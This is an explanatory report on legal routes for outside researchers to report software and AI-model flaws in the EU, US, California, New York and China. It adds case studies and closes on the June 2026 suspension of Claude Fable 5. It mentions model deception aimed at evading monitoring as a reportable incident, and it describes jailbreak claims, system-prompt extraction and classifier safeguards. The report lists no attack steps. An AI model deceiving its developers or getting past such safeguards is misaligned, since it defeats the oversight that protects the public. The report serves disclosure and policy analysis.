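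### Software vulnerabilities in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. They submit these reports through one platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

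The duty does not cover a vulnerability that only a good-faith researcher has exploited. If the student reports the email leak and the company finds no sign of an attack, this law lets the company fix the leak without telling any authority. The law also covers products more clearly than online services. It would apply to an email assistant that customers install, including the company servers it depends on, but it may not apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

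From 11 December 2027, the same law will give outsiders a right to report any vulnerability voluntarily. Until then they can rely on an older directive, NIS2, which requires each member state to let people report vulnerabilities to a designated response team, anonymously if they wish. The team must ensure "diligent follow-up action". Some countries were late in putting the directive into national law, so the quality of the service varies. Even so, NIS2 sets out the clearest duty that any of these authorities owes to an outside finder, and it applies well to the email leak.

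### CISA and its new platform

In the United States, anyone can report a vulnerability to CISA, whose *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers AI. The agency checks the report, works with the vendor on a fix, gives users time to apply it and then publishes the vulnerability. If the vendor does not respond or refuses a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, whether or not a patch exists. The programme sets no deadline for answering the person who sent the report, and it does not let CISA order a private company to fix its product.

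CISA's legal authority concerns vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure", so it might decline a report about a small company's email assistant. Federal law defines a security vulnerability as something that could help defeat a security control. A security control is a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. The email leak clearly meets this definition of a vulnerability, and bad dieting advice does not. A jailbreak meets it only if a model's refusal to discuss weapons counts as protecting the system, which is doubtful.

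Researchers also have to use the right website. CISA used to take reports through Carnegie Mellon's VINCE system. On 17 September 2026 it moved to VINCE-NT, a version it manages itself, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). All reports for CISA must go through VINCE-NT after 17 November, according to the notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. CERT/CC still accepts reports through VINCE, which is where FLARE-AI sent security reports when it launched in July. A researcher who reports through FLARE-AI and wants CISA to act may therefore also need to file with VINCE-NT.

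US agencies use a formal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence or military use. A researcher might worry that the government would keep her finding secret, but CISA says the review does not apply to vulnerabilities reported through its disclosure programme. That promise is valuable, though it is easier to trust if CISA publishes the flaws it receives.

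### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find with AI. It does not take reports of jailbreaks, bad advice or other flaws in AI models. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it with AI developers and companies that run critical infrastructure.

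Gold Eagle is meant to collect the many AI-generated vulnerability reports, remove duplicates, check which flaws are real and get the most urgent patches to the people who need them. Participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it mainly as a way to coordinate work, not to order companies to fix flaws. Gold Eagle does not replace ordinary disclosure. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) quotes CISA's instruction to keep using VINCE for traditional reports. Gold Eagle might help a student who used an AI model to find a bug in a hospital's software, but probably not one who found a flaw in the AI model itself.

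Experts whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month after the launch had several doubts:

- **Reach:** Katie Moussouris pointed out that the clearinghouse can only prevent duplicate searches among its own members. Other researchers will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers.
- **Staff:** She said that CERT/CC, which receives the sorted reports, did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months.
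- **Security:** A central store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for criminals and foreign governments.
- **Leadership:** The Treasury has neither CERT/CC's decades of trust with researchers nor experience of coordinating disclosure.
- **Need:** Alex Stamos thought the private sector was already doing the work well, and that the government should rebuild CISA instead of creating something new.

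In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris also argues that a central body cannot set one order for installing patches that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She notes that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, about 6%, had patches, though she adds that the dashboard was out of date. If most flaws are waiting to be fixed, a better system for collecting reports will not help much by itself.

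The doubts about staff and security are the most convincing, because they would apply even if every company joined. Stamos is less persuasive on the need for Gold Eagle, since curl and other volunteer projects were struggling with reports before it existed. Some critics also have an interest in the outcome. Moussouris sells advice on disclosure, and Dan Lorenc, who called the focus on checking reports "probably a bit outdated", runs a company with a rival coordination project.

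Lorenc and others thought government could usefully tell people about flaws and what to do about them. Officials know which flaws foreign spies are likely to use, and that knowledge could help a water company decide what to patch first. Moussouris also thought a clearinghouse could help maintainers if it checked reports before passing them on. She wanted it to measure repair times from the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had worked.

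Companies also need to know their legal position before sharing reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some sharing from lawsuits and regulatory enforcement, but Wiley Rein warned in early September that the Act would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. Reports made through CISA's disclosure programme are exempt from the equities review, but it is unclear whether findings that enter through Gold Eagle are too, because the White House's launch statement did not extend the exemption to them.

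### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

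The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

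Three of these types of reportable incident require someone to have been harmed. Stealing a frontier model's weights, for example, is not reportable if nobody is hurt. Deception is reportable without harm, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exclusion makes sense for a developer's routine tests, which would otherwise produce many reports. But it may also rule out an outside researcher's best evidence of deception, which probably came from a test designed to provoke it.

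Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. The form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. It does not have to acknowledge a public report, explain a decision or tell the person who filed it what happened next.

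SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records law, so a researcher cannot use that law to find out what happened to a report. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reports that even legislators may receive versions without details that companies call trade secrets. From 1 January 2027 the office must also produce an annual summary, but only of incidents it has reviewed, so the summary could correctly omit incidents that outsiders reported if nobody read their reports.

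Other parts of SB 53 may be more useful to outsiders. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a way to contact it. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If a company says that its filters reliably block help with biological weapons and an outside biologist shows that they do not, her evidence could interest the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The company would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

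SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover the biologist. She may report an incident to California, but SB 53 has no safe harbour to protect her if the developer objects to how she discovered it or says that reporting it broke her NDA.

California has since made rules for professional auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the governor signed two bills in September. One sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations. The other creates a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from carrying out "covered AI audits", which assess internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The ban should not affect a student who tests a public chatbot, because she is not doing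 such an audit, but a registered auditor's findings will probably carry more official weight than hers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law and sets the same 24-hour reporting deadline for those that pose imminent danger. Developers must report other incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours.

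New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so an outsider's report could start them. Suppose a researcher sends a developer convincing evidence of a critical incident on 1 March 2027, and the developer finishes its own investigation on 20 March. In New York, the developer's report would be due on 4 March. In California, if the developer treated 20 March as the day of discovery, it would have until 4 April. A researcher should therefore keep proof of when her evidence arrived.

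New York's office must also review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Its first annual summary is not due until January 2028. Large developers face higher fines than in California, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only the attorney general can sue. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and does not guarantee a reply to the person who found the problem.

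RAISE could become more useful to researchers without another vote, because the new office can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements. For example, the office could require developers to report serious safeguard failures before anyone is hurt. It could also acknowledge every public report within a week, which would take few resources and let researchers know that the office had received their evidence.

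### The federal bills

No federal law gives outside researchers a right to report a dangerous AI model and receive a response. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three main proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

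The bills' main provisions assign testing to government and include little about unsolicited findings. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The bills could still help outside researchers in two indirect ways, though neither would entitle them to an answer. A regulator with its own evaluators could check the biologist's jailbreak, which the Californian emergency office may not have the staff to do. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some unintended harm that their models cause to others, which would make earlier outside reports more useful in court.

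### China's 48-hour rule

China requires far more reporting from companies than Europe or the United States does. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies that provide network products, including software, must report a vulnerability in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. The rules encourage outsiders who find vulnerabilities to tell the vendor and report to official platforms, but do not guarantee them a response.

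Finders in China generally may not publish a vulnerability before the vendor has a patch, unless they and the vendor agree that early publication is necessary and they report to the authorities first. They may not release tools designed to exploit the vulnerability, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. If a researcher in Shanghai found a weakness common to several AI coding assistants, she could tell each affected vendor but not a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC.

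The main objection to China's reporting rule is that the Chinese government learns about flaws before most users can protect themselves. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council think tank, traced how the industry ministry shares vulnerability reports with other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw two days after the vendor might have weeks to use it. The evidence that the state has access to these flaws is stronger than the evidence of how often it uses them, because outsiders rarely see how a spy learned about a flaw.

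A case from 2021 suggests that the Chinese authorities want finders to report quickly as well. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in much of the world's software, and the company followed normal international practice by telling the volunteers who maintained it. According to Chinese media, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

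Dozens of security experts warned in 2023 that a 24-hour reporting rule in a draft of Europe's Cyber Resilience Act would create a store of unpatched flaws for governments to misuse. The final European rule is narrower than China's because it covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. Keeping those secret protects users much less, and a warning can help defenders. China's rule also covers flaws that may be known only to the finder and the vendor, which are the most valuable to spies.

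This affects researchers outside China. If the student reports a vulnerability in a Chinese company's email assistant, she should assume that the Chinese government will know about it within two days. Reporting it is still usually better than leaving users exposed, but she may want to tell other affected developers on the same day.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover some behavioural flaws, which the 48-hour rule is not designed for. They also give users the right to complain to the authorities if a service breaks the law or the rules. The student could use that right to report harmful advice, but it does not include a deadline for an answer.

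### Company duties and outsiders' rights

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Channel | Duty on companies | Right of outsiders | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, products | Serious-incident reports for high-risk systems, with the main rules postponed | Anyone may complain of a breach | Take the complaint into account |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents without undue delay | No general right. The scientific panel may send alerts, and companies that use a model may complain | The Commission may evaluate the model |
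| EU software rules | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours | Anyone may report a vulnerability under NIS2 | Follow up diligently |
| CISA | None under its disclosure programme | Anyone may report a vulnerability | No deadline for a reply |
| Gold Eagle | None, because participation is voluntary | No separate right | No public commitment to reply |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Anyone may report such an incident | Review developers' reports, but not necessarily the public's |
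| New York, RAISE, from January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Anyone may report such an incident | Review developers' reports, but not necessarily the public's |
| China | Report vulnerabilities within 48 hours | Finders may report vulnerabilities, and users may complain about generative AI | No fixed deadline for a reply |

The biggest gap concerns dangerous safeguard failures that have not yet hurt anyone. If the biologist finds a universal jailbreak, it does not count as a serious incident in Europe or a critical safety incident in California or New York. It may not be a vulnerability under CISA's definition, and Gold Eagle does not handle it. She can write to any of these authorities, but the finding fits no clear legal category. She would probably do best to check with a lawyer whether her NDA allows disclosure, then send the AI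 Office a short description without the working prompts and offer the rest through a secure channel.

Many behavioural flaws have no formal route to governments. Sycophancy, for example, may slightly harm many people without violating the EU AI Act or causing any deaths. In the United States, a student could report a dieting chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission if the company had made misleading claims about its safety for teenagers, but the Commission does not resolve individual reports.

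Governments can act on a finding even when it has no formal route to them. The US government did so in June 2026, when it issued an export-control order after a report of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.

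## What authorities have done with outside findings

When an authority acts soon after researchers publish a flaw, the finding may have been the only reason, one of several, or unrelated. The best evidence is usually in the authority's own documents, which can show when it learned of the flaw, what reasons it gave for acting, and whether it mentioned the researchers. American regulators clearly used outside findings about Jeeps in 2015 and about heart devices in 2017. The link between research and official action is weaker for the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok produced in 2026, and there is hardly any link for the open database that researchers found at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025.

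### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek became famous within days in January 2025 for a cheap and capable chatbot. The security firm Wiz examined its systems and "within minutes" found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password, according to Fortune (2025). The database contained users' chat histories, operational details and API secrets, which work like passwords between programs, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. Wiz told DeepSeek, which by Wiz's account closed the database in less than an hour. Wiz published the finding on 29 January.

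Several governments acted against DeepSeek in the same three weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Authority | Action | Main ground it announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–30 January | Italy's data protection authority | Questioned DeepSeek, then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy law |
| 31 January | Governor of Texas | Banned it from state devices | Links to the Chinese Communist Party |
| 31 January | Taiwan's digital ministry | Barred government bodies from using it | National security and data transfers to China |
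| 4 February | Australia's Home Affairs department | Ordered it off government devices | Security risk, including a foreign government's power over the data |
| 15 February | South Korea's privacy commission | Suspended new downloads | Privacy law |

None of these announcements cited the open database as a reason. Italy sent its questions the day before Wiz published, so the finding cannot have started that case. The Italian authority said it issued the order because DeepSeek's answers were inadequate, including a claim that European law did not apply to the company. Australia came closest to a security argument, but it was worried about what Beijing could demand, and securing the database would not have addressed that. Australia's risk analysis is not public, so Wiz's finding may have played some part.

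In early February, two members of the US Congress proposed banning DeepSeek from federal devices, citing research by the security firm Feroot rather than Wiz's. Feroot had found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send user data to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. That finding fitted a fear about China that legislators already had, whereas the unprotected database Wiz found was a mistake that a start-up in any country could make.

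The database appears in one official record. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) classes the exposure as an AI incident because it counts the exposure of user data as harm that has already happened. But the OECD's monitor collects news reports and cannot order a company to do anything. DeepSeek had fixed the flaw by the time most officials heard of it, so they had nothing urgent to order, though they could still have investigated who else had copied the data.

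### Counting Grok's images

From 29 December 2025, users of the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* cites a count by the firm Peryton Intelligence that shows the trend peaking on 2 January with 199,612 requests.

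Several groups analysed the images Grok produced. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined about 20,000 from the week around New Year. It reported in early January that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether the images were sexual. Staff checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the first 11 days.

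The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. It also reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images it examined as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made would be sexualised, or some 270,000 a day. The two results are reasonably close, given that CCDH also counted men and children and covered slightly different dates.

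CCDH's sample was large enough to give its main estimate of 3 million images a 95% interval of only about 30,000 either side. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less precise, with an interval of about 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images, but 23,000 is the middle of that range.

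Mistakes in sorting the images could affect the estimate more than chance. The Decoder calls CCDH's analysis AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both may be right if software sorted the images and people then checked them. If the reviewers mistook an adult for a child in one of every 1,000 sexualised images of adults, about 13 of the 101 images would be errors, and the estimate for children would be about 3,000 too high. Mistaking children for adults would lower the estimate.

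CCDH counted people in swimwear as sexualised, and it did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. The 3 million figure is therefore also not a count of victims or crimes. Even so, an estimate of 19,000 children would have justified action as much as one of 28,000.

### What regulators did about Grok

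Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened an investigation into X in the second week of January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes Ofcom as citing "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok around the same time, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

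X restricted the feature that same day, although the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not publish its count until 22 January, the date of Gilmour's (2026) report, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. The best-known figures about the scandal therefore came too late to prompt Ofcom's investigation or X's restrictions. The AI Forensics count came early enough to be among the reports that worried Ofcom, but Ofcom's statement named no researchers. Ordinary users had also been complaining, and anyone with an X account could see the images.

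The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission was probably preparing a case before CCDH's count existed, because it had ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok. CCDH published the count four days before the case opened, but it is unknown whether this hurried the decision.

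The investigations have been much slower than the first reactions. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom was also concerned about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist content. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new rule or should have enforced the ones it had, and treats the Commission's investigation as a test of whether the Commission can enforce the DSA.

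The counts may be more useful in these later stages. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample, about 29 images, were still on X on 15 January. A regulator judging a company's whole system needs to know how often the company misses such images, and that takes a sample rather than a single complaint. American legislators also have the New York Times figures, because the House Judiciary Committee's documents for 4 February include the article. This shows only that somebody submitted it.

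### The Jeep recall

In 2013, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with a car's controls from a computer plugged into it. In Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller says the manufacturers "blew us off" because the attack needed physical access, so the pair decided to do it remotely. They succeeded with a Jeep Cherokee, whose radio had a mobile internet connection.

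The dates below come from the researchers' paper, published by IOActive (2015), and from a chronology that the carmaker Fiat Chrysler gave the road-safety regulator, NHTSA (FCA US (2015) is the company's American arm):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside tester finds a potential vulnerability in the radios and Fiat Chrysler learns of it |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek first report a flaw to the company |
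| May 2015 | They report that an attacker can reach the car over the mobile network |
| 15 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler tells NHTSA that it plans to offer owners a software update |
| 20 July 2015 | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* publishes an article about the attack, and NHTSA asks for a safety recall |
| 23 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler agrees to recall about 1.4 million vehicles |

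NHTSA's file leaves little doubt that the demonstration mattered. Its *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened a follow-up investigation on 24 July, recorded no complaints, crashes or injuries. The only evidence it listed under failures was the public demonstration and the researchers' report. Fiat Chrysler also credited the researchers by name in its second chronology, when it extended the recall to some Jeep Renegades. The government advisory, US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, notes that they tested the patch.

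The press's contribution is harder to judge. NHTSA requested the recall on the day the article came out, six days after learning of the problem and one day after receiving the researchers' report. The article may have turned a planned software update into a recall, or the report alone may have been enough.

NHTSA also had strong legal powers, and Fiat Chrysler was in no position to resist because it was already in trouble over its handling of 23 earlier recalls. The company's committee decided that the vulnerability was not legally a defect, but it agreed to the recall out of "an abundance of caution". Its letter to owners, FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, nevertheless said the company had decided that a safety defect existed. In September, NHTSA (2015) demanded the results of all the company's penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into its own systems), which an outside researcher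 could never have obtained by asking. It warned of fines of up to $7,000 a day, to a maximum of $17.35 million.

Fiat Chrysler had also already released an update to fix the problem on 16 July, and about a week later the mobile carrier closed the remote route into the cars without owners having to do anything. By July 2017 the company had repaired 1,397,612 of the 1,416,832 recalled vehicles, nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

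The publicity also produced some false alarms. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2016, it had 30 reports from owners who blamed hackers for thefts or strange behaviour by their cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) says that 26 of them arrived after the *Wired* article. NHTSA confirmed no hacking in any of them, and most were about things like the radio or the air conditioning.

### The quieter General Motors case

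By 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, had taken control of almost everything except the steering in a General Motors car through its OnStar system. They told GM and federal regulators privately instead of publicising the maker's name. GM took nearly five years to protect millions of vehicles, according to UW CSE's *Wired magazine* (2015). The regulator they told in 2010 was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, according to SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw*.

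Both cases involved the same regulator and the same sort of attack, and the publicised one led to a recall within days, but the industry had changed between them. GM tried several times to fix the flaw and failed, partly because the attack was so far ahead of its time, according to the article that the university quotes. In 2010 NHTSA would have been asking GM for a repair that GM did not know how to make. Publicity might have helped GM find one sooner, but it would also have alerted attackers to cars that nobody could protect.

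### St. Jude's heart devices

MedSec's findings concerned St. Jude Medical's implanted heart devices and the Merlin@home transmitter, a home unit that sends readings to the patient's doctor. Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet against St. Jude's shares, agreed to pay MedSec a licence fee and a percentage of any profits, according to *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*. The two firms disclosed the deal when Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

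University of Michigan researchers soon questioned the evidence. They produced the same error messages that MedSec had presented as proof of an attack, with no security flaw involved. Their leader, Kevin Fu, called the report inconclusive but was careful not to call it false (Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016)). St. Jude had received no warning, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back*. It accused the firms of spreading false information to profit from the fall in its share price and sued them (Fortune's *St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016)).

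The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, confirmed that there were vulnerabilities on 9 January 2017, 137 days after the report became public. Someone who tampered with the transmitter could change the commands sent to an implanted device, and this might drain the device's battery or deliver the wrong shocks. The FDA advised patients to keep using the transmitter because the health benefits outweighed the risk. *Class 1 Recall* (Payne, 2017) reproduces the FDA's notice, which does not name MedSec.

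CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) credits MedSec with finding the flaw, rates its severity at 8.9 out of 10 and says that St. Jude had validated it. In April, FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, criticised the company for, among other things, failing to follow its own procedures when it evaluated "a third party report, dated August 25, 2016". The Muddy Waters report has the same date.

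The same letter shows that St. Jude had been warned much earlier. An assessment the company commissioned, dated April 2014, found that several risks were not adequately controlled, but the company later rated them acceptable. MedSec had said it feared St. Jude would ignore a private report. The 2014 assessment makes that fear more believable, but it does not excuse giving an investor months of notice without also warning patients.

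Only part of what the FDA did can be credited to MedSec. Much of the warning letter was about batteries that could run out early, a separate problem that the FDA linked to a death. The FDA's confirmation concerned the transmitter and did not address Fu's criticism of the error messages.

After the first patch, MedSec's chief executive said that serious flaws remained, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. Her claim gained support in August 2017, when the FDA announced new software for 465,000 pacemakers (BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017)). CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) again credited MedSec. RAPS calls the update the FDA's first recall over a cybersecurity risk. Abbott later settled its case against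 Muddy Waters, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*.

### What made officials act

| | DeepSeek | Grok | Jeep | St. Jude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could others check the finding? | Only until DeepSeek closed the database | Yes, by looking at X | Yes, with a car and specialist skills | Partly, and specialists disagreed |
| Main legal power | Privacy law and control of government devices | Online safety law | Vehicle recall law | Medical device law |
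| Was a remedy available? | DeepSeek had already applied it | X could restrict the feature | Yes, before the recall | Yes, on the day the FDA confirmed the flaws |
| Press attention before officials acted | Heavy, mostly about DeepSeek itself | Heavy | An article on the same day | Heavy |
| Did officials cite the finding? | Not in the measures they announced | They cited "reports" without naming researchers | Yes | Yes |

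Legal powers explain the differences between these four cases better than press attention does, because all four were widely covered. NHTSA and the FDA could treat a security flaw as a fault in a product they already regulated, and could act before anyone was hurt. Most of the officials who acted against DeepSeek had powers over personal data or government purchasing, so they gave reasons that fitted those powers. A privacy regulator could have used the open database as evidence of poor security, but it already had an easier case against a company that denied being subject to the law.

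When authorities act seems to depend partly on whether a remedy is available. The FDA confirmed the St. Jude flaws on the day the patch became available, which spared patients months of worry about a danger they could do nothing about. NHTSA could ask for a recall because there was an update to install. This is discouraging for flaws in AI models, many of which have no complete fix, although a company can sometimes switch off or restrict the feature that causes the harm, as with Grok.

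A demonstration that anyone can check helps, but authorities can apparently act without one. The FDA acted on the St. Jude report even though outside specialists had found fault with it, because the agency could examine the devices and question the company itself. An authority without those powers depends much more on the strength of the researcher's evidence. In the Jeep and St. Jude cases, the company also had an earlier test that pointed to security problems, and the outside finding gave regulators a reason to look at how the company had handled that test.

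This evidence comes from a handful of cases that people remember because officials acted. Findings that officials did not act on rarely leave a public record, and the GM case is known mainly because a magazine revisited it after the Jeep recall. This can make publicity look more effective than it is. Suppose that researchers publicise 50 findings and quietly report another 1,000, and that officials act on 10% of each group. The public will probably hear about all 5 successes from the first group, but perhaps only 2 of the 100 from the second. Five of the seven known successes would then have involved publicity, even though publicity did not make officials more likely to act.

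The bias can also work the other way. If a regulator ignores nearly every unpublicized report, outsiders will not see that either, and publicity may matter even more than these cases suggest. Regulators could settle the question by publishing how many outside reports they receive, how many were already public, and what, if anything, they did about each kind.

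## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale that followed

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models three days after their release, following a report from Amazon that one of them could be jailbroken. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known US export control on a specific frontier model.

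Outsiders cannot check this case against official files as they can the Jeep and St. Jude cases, so they have had to rely mostly on accounts from Anthropic, anonymous officials and one security expert who had read Amazon's paper.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence the public had |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic's account of its safeguards and tests |
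| 10 June | A hacker claims on X to have jailbroken Fable 5 | The hacker's screenshots |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about Amazon's finding | None |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models and Anthropic shuts them down worldwide | Anthropic's short description of the finding |
| 13–16 June | Officials and security experts give their views | A summary of Amazon's paper, but not the paper |
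| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic's results from testing other models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The same |

### The release and a public jailbreak claim

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview could, on its own, find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards.

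The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is notified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material.

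On 10 June a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful answers from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek reports that the hacker also published what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and that this one had not. Obtaining the hidden instructions would matter little, since Anthropic publishes such instructions itself.

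The government issued its order two days after Pliny's post. Anthropic has since confirmed that the order followed a private report by Amazon. Some people had assumed that the post was the reason, and The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* described the order as a response to a public demonstration.

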